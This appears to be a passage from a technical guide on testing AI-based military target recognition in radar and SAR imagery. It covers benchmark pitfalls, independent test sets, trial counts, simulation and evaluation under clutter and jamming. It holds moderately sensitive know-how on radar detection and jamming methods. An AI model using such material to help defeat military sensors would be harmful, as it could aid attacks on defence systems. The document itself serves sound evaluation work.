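Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. Between April 2023 and October 2024, their contractor used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory area, woodland, bare soil and sandstone. The radar used four downward angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°), two bands (X and Ku) and four polarisations. The vehicles are sometimes off-centre in the image or hidden by trees and buildings. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya found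 that this includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems. About 97,000 is a fairer figure, which is still several times the size of MSTAR.

The tests change one condition at a time. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks, and the table gives the accuracy of two of them, SARATR-X and HDANet, along with the best result in each test. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 2.5%. SARATR-X was trained on a large collection of SAR images before it was trained on this task, and HDANet was trained to outline the vehicle as well as identify it. The laboratory that built the benchmark also developed both networks.

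| Change between training and test | SARATR-X | HDANet | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| Band: X to Ku | 89.2% | 79.5% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation: one to the other three | 84.6% | 63.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 39.9% | 32.9% | 43.1% |
| Scene: open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19.5% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Viewing direction: one sixth of the circle to the rest | 26.4% | 16.4% | 29.0% |

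No single network in the table achieved all the figures in the last column. The network that scored 96.4% under matched conditions correctly identified fewer than one vehicle in five when the scene changed. In a separate test, networks also had to draw a box around the vehicle, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one well enough. The best average precision in that test fell from 95.5% to 37.2% when the scene changed.

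The smaller training set might explain about ten points of the drop in scores on the scene test, and the change of scene must explain most of the rest. The scene test has 19,584 training images, compared with 68,091 for the random split, but SARATR-X still reached 85.2% in another matched test with only 18,071 training images and 50 classes.

The change is harsh, though, because only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear on bare soil, so the networks saw the other 29 only on sandstone during training. A developer with images from many kinds of ground should do better than 33.6%, but would need to show how much better on a scene it has not used.

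Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on this benchmark with a square of 80 × 80 pixels. The network's accuracy was:

| Input | New images, same mix of scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Central square only | 87.3% | 30.8% |

Hiding the surroundings raised the network's accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, so they had been causing errors. Despite its earlier training on radar images, SARATR-X made more use of the surroundings than Shaya's main network did, scoring 67.5% from them alone in the familiar scenes.

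The background explains only part of the drop in accuracy. With only the central square visible, accuracy still fell from 87.3% to 30.8%, so most of the drop remained without the surroundings. Trees and buildings can hide a vehicle or overlay it with their own echoes, which changes how the target itself appears. The square also includes some background, since a typical vehicle's box fills only about a third of it and the rest is ground. Conversely, some of the 63.3% may come from shadows. At a depression angle of 15°, a truck 3 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long, which could reach beyond the square.

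### Training on simulated images

Armed forces rarely have thousands of labelled radar images of an enemy's newest vehicle, so developers often train detectors on simulated images. The score then depends on how closely the simulated images resemble the test images.

The Air Force Research Laboratory released a benchmark for this problem, SAMPLE, in 2019. It pairs 1,345 measured images of ten vehicle classes with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. In the usual test, developers train a model on simulated images at depression angles of 14° to 16° and test it on 539 measured images at 17°.

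Scores on SAMPLE soon approached 100% too. In *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks* (2022), Melzer, Severa and Vineyard of Sandia reported 99.26%, which would be four errors in 539 images. They also examined how much performance varied between trained models, and warned of the possible consequences of training only on simulated data. *IRASNet* (2024) reached 97.40% with a different method.

SAMPLE is a favourable case, however. Its creators used detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles to make the simulated images match, which nobody could do for a vehicle known only from a few photographs. The images also cover only viewing directions from 10° to 80°, which leaves out views from straight ahead and from the side. Camus and colleagues report that methods that had scored almost 95% on SAMPLE fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

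Their own recent work is closer to the military problem. They took 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles from the internet, without adjusting them to match the real ones, and tested on measured MSTAR images from all directions. In 2025, combining two simulators gave almost 88% accuracy. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reported 86% with one fast simulator, and 87% after adding 30 variants of the ground surface. Radar waves bounce between the ground and the vehicle, so the ground's roughness changes how the vehicle itself looks. Ignoring that variation in training could lower accuracy by more than 4%.

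These scores are lower than 99%, but they may be better evidence that a network recognises vehicles. A network trained on simulated ground, with the clutter level varied at random, cannot have learned which patch of MSTAR grass goes with which tank. The evidence is still limited, because the simulation copied the known properties of the MSTAR radar and the group tested its method on the same images over several years of development.

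### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the easiest way to compare two methods with everything else equal. Camus and colleagues could compare their simulators fairly because they used the same 3D models, learning algorithm and test images for both. Benchmarks also help to locate weaknesses. The ATRNet-STAR results suggest that a developer with limited money should worry about new scenes and angles before a new radar band.

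A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. A classifier that cannot tell apart ten centred vehicles on open grass is unlikely to manage in a town, but success on the grass shows only that it can pass the easiest test. Simple controls make a good result more informative. Shaya recommends reporting the scores for the surroundings alone and the vehicle alone beside every main score, which takes two extra training runs.

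A public benchmark is not an independent test set, because the developer already has the images and the answers. Even a team that never trains on the test images can still choose the design that scores best on them. Ross and Mossing (1999) wrote that the MSTAR programme had gained a more mature understanding of independence in evaluation.

### Questions to ask of a score

**How did the developers split the data?** ATRNet-STAR's matched test assigns 70% of the images to training at random. The radar recorded nearly every view in four polarisations, so the training set usually contains other images of the same vehicle, from the same direction, on the same spot as a test image. If the split treats each image separately, the chance that at least one of the three other images is in the training set is $1-0.3^3$, or about 97%. The 96.4% score and the 63.3% score from surroundings alone therefore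 partly measure how well a network recognises scenes from its training set. Splitting by place, date or individual vehicle would be a stronger test. The same question applies to camera detectors, including the one on the Army War College's sample model card, whose test photographs came from the same collection as its training photographs.

**What stayed the same?** The 89.2% for a change of radar band came from the same vehicles, places and angles, so it supports a claim only about a new band under those conditions. The amount of training data matters as well, because a developer who adds angles and images together cannot tell which of them improved the score. Shaya gave every network 230 images per class and varied only the depression angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Adding angles did not help, because each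 angle then had fewer images. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, while dividing the same number of images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%.

**Did the test include objects that the network did not know?** In the standard MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR tests, every vehicle belongs to a class from the training set, so "unknown" is never the right answer. Such tests can't reveal errors like those of the 1997 classifier that mistook light utility vehicles for armoured personnel carriers. Missing angles for known classes can cause similar errors. Shaya trained networks on all 40 vehicle types at 15°, but on only 30 of them at 60°. At 60°, the networks correctly named the other ten types in just 9.0% of images and gave 89.5% of the images the name of one of the 30. Accuracy had been 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. The networks seem to have learned that an image from a steep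 angle must show one of the types they were trained on at that angle. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the networks had no "unknown" option, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when a system must always pick a name. Since a radar operator knows the angle, Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is too far from that of the nearest reference image.

**How much did results vary between runs?** Training starts from random values, so the same code can produce better and worse networks. Shaya's three runs varied by only about 0.1 points on the standard MSTAR test. They varied more on new scenes, and the choice of training method made a larger difference. On new scenes, Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X ahead of ConvNeXt, by 19.5% to 16.5%, but Shaya found ConvNeXt ahead, by 22.8% to 16.8%. In Li and colleagues' work, starting ConvNeXt-Tiny from weights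 learned on photographs raised its MSTAR accuracy from 55% to 98%. An average can also hide poor results on particular vehicles. In the experiment with missing types, accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, depending mostly on which ten types were missing. A supplier should report results for every run and every class, and say whether the version for sale comes from a typical run or the best one.

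## Building an independent test set and deciding how many trials are enough

An independent test uses data that the developer has never seen, unlike a public benchmark. How much data it needs depends on the limits stated in the claim, how many trials are really independent, and how many conditions the claim covers.

### The four kinds of data

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 separates the data behind a detector into four kinds.

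| Data | Purpose | Who holds it | Relation to the other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developer, who gives testers access | Real, synthetic or both |
| Validation | Guides design choices, such as the number of layers in a network | Developer, who gives testers access | Same population as the training data |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Developer and testers share it | May come from the same population |
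| Independent test | Measures operational performance | Operational test agency | No item in common with the other three; includes unfamiliar cases |

The programme manager and the operational test agency jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps the agency withhold the independent test set. The manual gives few other details about this person, so it is worth asking who employs the agent and whether the agent also works for the developer.

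Withholding matters even if the developer is completely honest. Recall the invented radar that had to track at least 80% of drones, where 87 tracks in 100 passes would support the claim. Suppose the developer builds 20 versions, each with a true rate of exactly 80%, and runs them all on a shared set of 100 passes. Each version has just under a 5% chance of reaching 87. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version did so would be

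$$1-0.953^{20} \approx 62\%$$

Versions of the same detector tend to miss the same drones, so the real chance would be lower, though still higher than for a single version.

An independent set can become a less reliable test in the same way if the developer receives detailed results after every attempt. The agency can slow this by returning only summary results and by adding new data. The manual already provides for the independent set to grow over time.

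The independent set must also include spurious or erroneous inputs and conditions that were missing from the training data. A test on familiar scenes alone would have missed the fall in accuracy that ATRNet-STAR revealed.

Official advice on this is not entirely consistent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the training data for testing, part of which may become the independent set. It also advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. Testing on similar data is a sensible way to find out whether a model has memorised its training data, but it cannot show how a detector performs in a new country. To test that, the agency has to collect or commission its own data.

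"No item in common" is also a weak requirement, because two frames of the same truck taken a second apart count as different items. Requiring separate places, dates and vehicles, as for benchmarks, would be stricter.

These safeguards need a test office with the staff and authority to enforce them. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports cuts to the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics say they could lead to costly mistakes. Without public reports, outsiders will also find it harder to learn whether a test used withheld data. The Barrier Removal Board that War on the Rocks described could presumably waive a requirement to withhold test data, unless a statute separately imposes it.

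### Two measures of adequacy

The manual calls for test agencies to define what makes a test adequate. Its two example measures are how much the test data differ from the training data and how well the test data match the operating environment, including which features occur together. It sets no formula or pass mark for either.

A simple version of the difference measure finds the nearest training item to each test item and averages the distances:

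$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j d(x_i,t_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is a test item, $t_j$ a training item, and $d$ a distance between their features. If $D$ is close to zero, the test mostly repeats the training data. A large $D$ does not guarantee a useful test, though. Holiday photographs would be very different from a set of tank images but useless for testing a tank detector.

An invented example shows how the matching measure could work. A detector must cope with four backgrounds (grassland, forest, town and desert), three jamming levels (including none), three viewing angles, and targets with and without camouflage. This gives 53 possible pairs of conditions, such as "forest and strong jamming" or "low angle and camouflage". If testers record every combination except those with the jammer on outside the desert, each condition still appears somewhere in the data. However, two jamming levels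 are missing from three backgrounds, so the data cover only 47 of the 53 pairs, or 89%.

That 89% would look good in a report, but an army expecting to fight in forests would care mostly about the missing pairs. Counting pairs also ignores how much data each one has, so a single image of a forest under strong jamming would be enough to count that pair as covered.

A test set needs to both differ from the training data and match the intended deployment. Snowfield data may differ greatly from the training data but be irrelevant to a desert deployment, while data from the right desert may come from the same place as the developer's training data. Nobody knows exactly where the next battle will be, so the manual tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. The test set can therefore match the real deployment only as well as those scenarios do.

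### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a detector finds a target with probability $R$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ detections in a row is $R^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is at least $R$, testers need a run so long that a detector with a rate of exactly $R$ would produce it with a probability of at most $1-C$:

$$R^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

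The inequality changes direction because $\ln R$ is negative. For $R = 0.95$ and $C = 0.95$, the result is 58.4, so the test needs 59 trials without a failure. If the testers allow one failure, the condition becomes

$$R^n + n(1-R)R^{n-1} \le 1-C$$

The table gives the number of trials needed at 95% confidence and the chance that an excellent detector, one that truly finds 99% of targets, would pass.

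| Rate to show | Trials, no failure allowed | Chance that a 99% detector passes | Trials, one failure allowed | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 75% | 46 | 92% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% | 93 | 76% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% | 473 | 5% |

A test that requires 59 trials without a failure would reject the excellent detector almost half the time. Adding 34 trials and allowing one failure considerably improves the detector's chance of passing. A detector whose true rate is not clearly above 99% will nearly always fail a test meant to show 99%. The smallest test that could support a claim is therefore often a poor choice. Testers should also calculate a test's power, the chance that a detector as good as they expect would pass.

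The confidence level is also a choice. The British directive calls for confidence that matches the risk of failure. That seems right, since a detector that cues a camera operator needs less proof than one that triggers a weapon.

The testers must fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan 59 trials, see one miss and then decide to continue to 93. This gives a detector with a true rate of 95% a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

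The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes a rule designed for stopping early, the sequential probability ratio test, and applies it to a system's failure rate. To distinguish a detector that finds 95% of targets from one that finds 80%, with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, testers would add 0.17 to a running total for each detection and subtract 1.39 for each miss. They would accept the detector if the total reaches +2.94 and reject it if the total reaches −2.94. Eighteen detections in a row at the start would be enough to accept it. On average, a 95% detector would need about 30 trials, while a test of fixed length would need 50.

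### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

All of these numbers assume independent trials. Video frames are not independent, because if a tree hides a truck in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. Let $m$ be the number of frames in each pass and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of any two frames in the same pass. The variance of the measured detection rate is then larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor called the design effect:

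$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 30 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.5 = 15.5$. A test with 100 passes has 3,000 frames, but these are equivalent to only $3{,}000/15.5$, or about 194, independent frames. If the detector missed nothing, treating all 3,000 frames as independent would overstate the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate as 99.9%, when the bound based on 194 frames is about 98.5%.

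Recording more passes would help much more than using a faster camera, which adds little information. At 300 frames per pass, the same 100 passes would provide 30,000 frames, but these would give only about as much information as 199 independent frames.

In practice, scoring each pass once is often better, because a detector that rarely misses leaves too few misses to estimate $\rho$. The testers have to define success before the test, because a supplier could otherwise switch definitions after seeing the results. For example, "found the truck in at least one of 30 frames" is far easier to achieve than "followed the truck for the whole pass".

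Passes can also be correlated when they share a vehicle, a driver or a morning's weather. If the testers make ten passes a day for ten days and the correlation within a day is 0.1, the 100 passes provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. MSTAR has the same problem because it has about 229 test images of each vehicle. If the correlation between images of one vehicle were 0.1 (an invented value), the 3,203 test images would provide about as much information as 135 independent ones.

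### The cost of covering every condition

The four backgrounds, three jamming levels, three angles and two camouflage states make $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$ combinations. Showing a 95% detection rate in each would take $72 \times 59 = 4{,}248$ independent trials without a miss. At 20 passes a day, that is about seven months of testing for one version of the software.

Under that plan, a detector with a true rate of 99% everywhere would have a 55% chance of passing in any one combination, but practically no chance of passing in all 72. A fair test would have to allow some misses, so it would need even more trials.

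Testers could instead run 59 trials in total, spread over the conditions, and claim 95% on average, but that average could hide a combination in which the detector always fails. A detector that found everything in 71 combinations and nothing in the other one would average 98.6%. An enemy who discovered the bad combination would use it as often as possible, and the detector could then perform far below its average.

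The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook on developmental testing that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers therefore have to run fewer live trials, and every method of reducing the number relies on an assumption in place of the trials not run.

**Combinatorial designs** include every pair of conditions without including every combination. In the example, 12 combinations cover every pair. Each cell below gives the angle and whether the target is camouflaged.

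| Background | No jamming | Moderate jamming | Strong jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland | Low, no | Middle, yes | Steep, no |
| Forest | Middle, yes | Steep, no | Low, yes |
| Town | Steep, no | Low, yes | Middle, no |
| Desert | Low, no | Middle, no | Steep, yes |

At 59 trials each, this takes 708 trials instead of 4,248. The design assumes that one or two conditions are enough to cause any serious failure. If the detector fails only at a low angle in a town under strong jamming, these trials would not reveal it. Covering every group of three conditions would take 36 combinations, or 2,124 trials. Combinatorial testing is well suited to ordinary software, where a fault usually appears every time its conditions occur. A detector may fail in only some trials under the same conditions, so each combination must be tested repeatedly.

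**Statistical models** use all the trials to estimate the effect of each condition. A common choice is logistic regression, which adds up effects on the log-odds of detection:

$$\ln\frac{P_D}{1-P_D} = \beta_0+\beta_{\text{background}}+\beta_{\text{jamming}}+\beta_{\text{angle}}+\beta_{\text{camouflage}}$$

This model requires estimating nine numbers instead of 72 separate detection rates. Every trial in the forest helps to estimate the effect of forest, whatever the angle. However, the model assumes the effects combine in this simple way. If a detector finds 95% of targets in easy conditions, 83% with camouflage and 79% under strong jamming, the model predicts about 49% when both camouflage and strong jamming are present. If the real figure is 20% because jamming hides the few bright points that camouflage leaves visible, the prediction will be much too high.

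Testers can add terms for pairs of conditions, which raises the count to 32 and requires more data. In an example test of an infrared countermeasure, the Department of Defense's simulation guidebook plots statistical power against the number of runs, both for single conditions and for pairs. Such a plot is a good way to check whether a planned test could detect an interaction between two conditions.

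Using a model to estimate performance between test points assumes that performance changes smoothly. The Department of Defense warns in its developmental guidebook that machine-learning systems lack the theory to justify this assumption and can react unpredictably to small changes in input. The assumption is safer for average detection rates, because averaging over many passes smooths out erratic answers to individual images. Testers can check it by leaving a few combinations of test conditions out of the model, predicting their results and then running those trials.

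**Bayesian methods** count earlier evidence towards the new test. Department of Defense policy encourages operational testers to use all relevant data, including the contractor's tests. Suppose the developer ran 60 trials without a miss and the testers give each one a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If they start by treating every detection rate as equally likely, and then see $n$ new trials without a miss, the probability that the true rate exceeds 95% is

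$$1-0.95^{\,n+60w+1}$$

To reach 95%, the testers need 58 new trials if they give the earlier trials no weight ($w = 0$) and 28 if they give them half weight ($w = 0.5$). At full weight ($w = 1$) they need none, which would mean no independent test. Because the weight largely determines the result, the testers should set and justify it before they see the new data. Full weight is justified only if the earlier trials used the same software version in comparable conditions and the developer reported all of them, which will rarely all be true.

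### Simulation as test evidence

Simulation can supply conditions that a test range cannot, such as an enemy jammer that nobody has captured or an attack by hundreds of drones. The main American rules for using simulations in testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed without changes in July 2026. The operational test agency must accredit each simulation for a specific use before the official runs, so one that is good enough for radar in open desert is not automatically acceptable for radar in a town.

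The manual prohibits validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. Testers can easily break this rule by accident, because the manual also promotes a cycle in which they predict a result, run a live test and then refine the simulation. Results used to refine the simulation cannot also validate it, so the next validation needs new live results.

A validation also needs enough live trials to show whether a simulation is wrong. Suppose a simulation predicts a 90% detection rate, and the testers get three detections in five live passes. Even if the prediction were right, three or fewer detections would occur about 8% of the time, so the testers could not conclude much. With 28 detections in 40 passes, they could reject the prediction with confidence. The manual requires a power analysis or similar calculation for this reason. Slides from the Institute for Defense Analyses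 likewise recommend using designed experiments to choose which live and simulated data to collect, and formal statistical tests to compare them.

A large number of simulated runs can give a false sense of precision. The manual explains that adding samples reduces statistical uncertainty but not systematic uncertainty. With a million simulated passes, the statistical uncertainty in a 90% detection rate is about ±0.06 percentage points. But if the simulated trees are too transparent to radar and this raises the rate by five points, even a million passes won't correct the error.

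The manual advises testers to extrapolate as little as possible beyond the live data. Where there are no live data, testers may be able to use physical laws or expert review, but the gap may prevent accreditation. The main limit on simulation as evidence is that it tends to be least certain in the conditions where live trials are hardest. US law does not count an assessment based only on simulation as an operational test.

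If the developer trained the detector on simulated images and the testers use the same simulator, the detector may do well by recognising the simulator's quirks. Testers should use a different simulator, or at least compare the simulator's output with real recordings. One method in the Department of Defense's developmental guidebook is to run principal components analysis separately on the real and synthetic data and compare the main ways in which each varies. Very different results suggest a flaw in the synthetic data.

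### Putting a limit on false alarms per hour

False alarms per hour need a different calculation, because there is no fixed number of trials. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After $T$ hours without one, the upper limit on the rate at confidence $C$ is

$$\lambda_U = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{T}$$

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3 when there are no false alarms. Three hours without a false alarm would therefore support a claim of at most one an hour, and three days without one would support a claim of at most one a day. The numerator rises to 4.74 for one false alarm, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. For the invented drone radar, which may produce at most one false track an hour, a 24-hour test could include up to 15 false tracks and still support the claim.

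The same method applies to false alarms per unit area. The 1993 Lincoln Laboratory test had one or two false alarms over 5 km², so the upper limit is 0.95 or 1.26 per km², about three to four times the published rate. The 1997 figure of about 0.1 per km² implies roughly three false alarms over 30 km², which gives an upper limit of 0.26 per km². At that limit, the 14,000 false alarms a day estimated for Global Hawk would become about 36,000.

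False alarms are rarely spread evenly over time. A flock of birds can cause twenty in a minute, with no more until dusk. Testers should count each burst as one event when they calculate the limit, but still report the total number of alarms, because the operator has to deal with all of them. They should also record in different weather and at different times of day, since three quiet hours at noon are little evidence of how many false alarms to expect at night.

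Recordings without targets are fairly cheap to make, so testers can often collect far more hours of clutter than of target passes. The detector must use the same software version and threshold on both kinds of recording. Otherwise, a supplier could measure detections at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one.

### Establishing what was really there

Testers can count misses and false alarms only if they have a record of what was in the scene, called ground truth. On a test range, the best source is usually independent of the sensor under test, such as satellite-navigation loggers on the vehicles, with clocks matched to the sensor's. The testers also need a rule for matching reports to targets. If they accept any report within 200 m of a tank, they will count as detections some reports that a 20 m rule would count as false alarms.

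Labelling the sensor's own images is cheaper but riskier, because labellers miss targets they cannot see. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks and the labellers find 80. The detector reports 76 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 that the labellers missed. Its measured detection rate is 95%, but its real rate is 80%, because the calculation leaves out the 20 missed tanks. The four correct reports among them also count as false alarms. The error is largest for camouflaged targets, where the test matters most.

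Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If a share $e$ of the objects labelled as targets are really something else, the measured detection rate is

$$P_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)P_D + e\,P_{FA}$$

where $P_{FA}$ is the detector's false alarm rate on those mislabelled objects. With a true detection rate of 99%, 3% wrong labels and a false alarm rate of 1%, the measured rate is about 96%. In a test with 299 trials, the wrong labels alone would produce about nine apparent misses, so nobody could show 99% with such data. More trials would not help, because this is a systematic error.

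When targets are rare, a few missing labels can greatly inflate the measured false alarm rate. In the earlier scene with 9,990 harmless objects, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms. If the labellers had overlooked another ten launchers and the detector reported them correctly, the test would count those reports as false alarms too, roughly doubling the total.

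The Department of Defense lists mislabelled data among the problems that testers can help to identify. Reviewing only the cases where the detector and the label disagree favours the detector, because reviewers would remove some of its apparent errors but never discover cases where it and the labeller had made the same mistake. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, without seeing either answer. If experts still cannot settle some cases, the testers can calculate the results twice, once counting the detector's answers in those cases as correct and once as errors. A claim that holds only in the first calculation needs better ground truth before anyone relies on it.

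## Measuring performance in clutter and under jamming

Echoes from hills, waves and buildings can obscure a target's echo, and an enemy may transmit signals to hide the target or imitate it. How much this interference degrades detection depends on its strength relative to the target's echo. A single detection rate, even from an independent test with many trials, describes performance at only one level of interference.

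### Setting a threshold from the surroundings

Clutter causes false alarms when it is bright enough to pass for a target, and misses when it swamps the target's echo. No fixed threshold suits both a calm sea and a town, so many radars adjust theirs continuously with a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, like the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory prescreener. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, describes a simple kind called cell averaging. The radar sorts echoes by distance into range cells. To test one cell, it adds up the power in $N$ reference cells on either side, leaving a gap of "guard cells" as the prescreener did. It reports a target when the power in the tested cell, $Z_0$, is large enough:

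$$Z_0 > K\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j$$

If clutter power follows an exponential distribution with the same mean in every cell, then

$$P_{FA} = (1+K)^{-N}, \qquad P_D = \left(1+\frac{K}{1+S}\right)^{-N}$$

where $S$ is the target's mean power divided by the clutter's. The clutter's own power does not appear in $P_{FA}$, so the false alarm rate stays the same when the whole scene gets brighter. Weinberg's examples use 32 reference cells and a $P_{FA}$ of 1 in 10,000, which puts the threshold at 10.7 times the average clutter. A target 100 times stronger than the clutter then has a 90% chance of detection. It isn't higher because the model assumes that the target's own echo fluctuates.

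The trouble starts when the reference cells do not resemble the tested cell. If $m_0$ is the mean power in the tested cell and $m_j$ the mean in reference cell $j$, the probability of a report is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+K m_j/m_0}$$

The table applies this formula to Weinberg's settings, with the same target echo in every row.

| Surroundings | Detection rate | False alarms per 10,000 cells |
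|---|---|---|
| Even clutter | 90% | 1 |
| One equally strong target among the reference cells | 68% | 0.04 |
| One target ten times stronger among the reference cells | 21% | 0.004 |
| Clutter edge, tested cell on the dark side | 56% | practically 0 |
| Clutter edge, tested cell on the bright side | 59% | 59 |

At the clutter edge, half the reference cells are ten times brighter than the other half, as might happen where sea meets land. The bright cells raise the threshold on the dark side, which hides the target. On the bright side, the threshold is too low because of the dark cells, and the false alarm rate, which is meant to stay constant, is 59 times too high. Weinberg's simulations show the same jump in false alarms at an edge, and a serious loss of detections near a strong second target.

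There are many CFAR variants, and each has a weakness. *Greatest-of* CFAR averages each side separately and uses the larger average. According to *A Low-Complexity Radar Detector Outperforming OS-CFAR for Indoor Drone Obstacle Avoidance* (2021), this helps at clutter edges but loses detections when several targets are close together. *Smallest-of* CFAR has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A third variant ranks the reference cells by power and uses one of them, such as the second strongest, so one bright neighbour has little effect. However, *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) notes that this variant performs worse where the clutter changes. A supplier should therefore report results for targets near a coastline and for targets flying in formation, because a buyer can't infer either from the fact that a radar uses CFAR.

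### What learned detectors change

A learned detector does not need a formula for the clutter. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes networks that learn the background from target-free recordings and flag any return that does not fit it. Neighbouring targets may also interfere less with detection. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) applies a fixed threshold to a neural network's output, so a second target does not raise the threshold for the first. However, Zhou and colleagues find that modern networks still use some ideas from CFAR.

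Unlike a CFAR detector, a network with a fixed threshold does not guarantee a constant false alarm rate. When the sea gets rougher everywhere, a CFAR detector raises its threshold immediately, but the network can rely only on what it learned from its training data. No equation gives the network's false alarm rate, so testers have to measure it in each kind of clutter.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how an operator might notice such a failure during use, when nobody knows which echoes are real targets. Averaging the detector's confidence tends to overstate its accuracy once the clutter has changed. Their method instead compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of targets and clutter in the training labels. On measured radar data, it estimated performance better than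 other label-free methods.

In war, the method may not distinguish a confused detector from a real increase in targets. Suppose 5% of the training cells contained targets and the detector now reports targets in 20%. Clutter may have confused it, or the enemy may have launched a mass attack, in which case a perfect detector would produce the same shift. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that outputs alone generally can't determine true performance without further assumptions, so their estimate can't replace a labelled test, though it could be a good reason to run one.

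Testers can also record real clutter and add artificial targets of known strength. *A Model and Data Dual-driven Approach for Multitargets Detection under Mainlobe Jamming* (2025) describes trials with six such targets, at strengths from 20 to 30 dB, and plots both detection and false alarm probability against strength. One of the comparison methods had a false alarm probability of up to 2.67%, which a graph of detections alone would not have shown. This approach needs fewer recordings because each can be reused for many target strengths. However, an artificial target casts no shadow and its echo does not bounce off the ground, so the results may overstate performance against vehicles among trees or buildings.

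### Noise jamming and false targets

Noise jamming raises the background noise until it hides the real echo. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, a US Air Force Academy course text, explains that a jammer has limited power, so its operator must choose how to spread it over frequency. *Spot* jamming concentrates the power on one narrow band, which a radar can avoid by changing frequency. *Barrage* jamming covers the whole band, but spreading the power over ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of it at the frequencies the radar is receiving. *Swept* jamming moves a narrow spot across the band, so it hits each frequency only part of the time.

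In false-target jamming, the jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies that appear as false targets. A radar finds weak echoes with a matched filter, which boosts any signal that resembles the radar's pulse. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Active Deception* explains that a good copy gets the same boost as a real echo and can look brighter. Changing the waveform between pulses helps expose the copies.

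The two kinds of jamming produce different errors. Steady noise raises the power in the reference cells along with the tested cell, so a CFAR detector keeps its false alarm rate while its detection rate falls sharply. A test that measured only false alarms would miss this effect. False targets may add many false detections while barely changing the detection rate of real targets, so a test that measured only that rate could miss them.

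A jammer can also place a copy of the radar's pulse on top of the real echo and then delay it a little more with each pulse, which drags the radar's track away from the aircraft. Each microsecond of delay moves the apparent target by 150 m. If testers accept any report within 200 m of the aircraft, they will still count the track as correct after the first microsecond of delay, so they should also record the position error over time.

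### Why one ratio is not enough

Engineers express the strength of interference as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) or a signal-to-jamming ratio (SJR). If $E_{\text{tar}}$, $E_{\text{n}}$ and $E_{\text{jam}}$ are the energies of the target echo, the noise and the jamming,

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{tar}}}{E_{\text{n}}}, \qquad \text{SJR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{tar}}}{E_{\text{jam}}}$$

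The unit is the decibel (dB). At 0 dB the two energies are equal, at 10 dB the target has ten times as much, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

A signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB can describe an easier task than it seems to. In an invented example, an aircraft occupies 20 of the 1,000 range cells in a profile. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the aircraft's energy, but it is spread over fifty times as many cells. Within its own 20 cells, the aircraft is therefore five times stronger than the noise, or 7 dB above it. Applying a matched filter also changes the ratio. Two suppliers can both claim 80% at −10 dB for tasks of different difficulty, so they need to report where in the processing they measured the ratio and over how many cells.

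Averaging over several ratios can also hide large differences between detectors. Suppose detector A finds 95% of targets at 0 dB, 85% at −5 dB and 30% at −10 dB, while detector B finds 72%, 70% and 68%. Both average 70%, but an army that expects strong jamming would want B, and one that expects little would want A. A developer could also raise A's average by adding tests at 0 dB.

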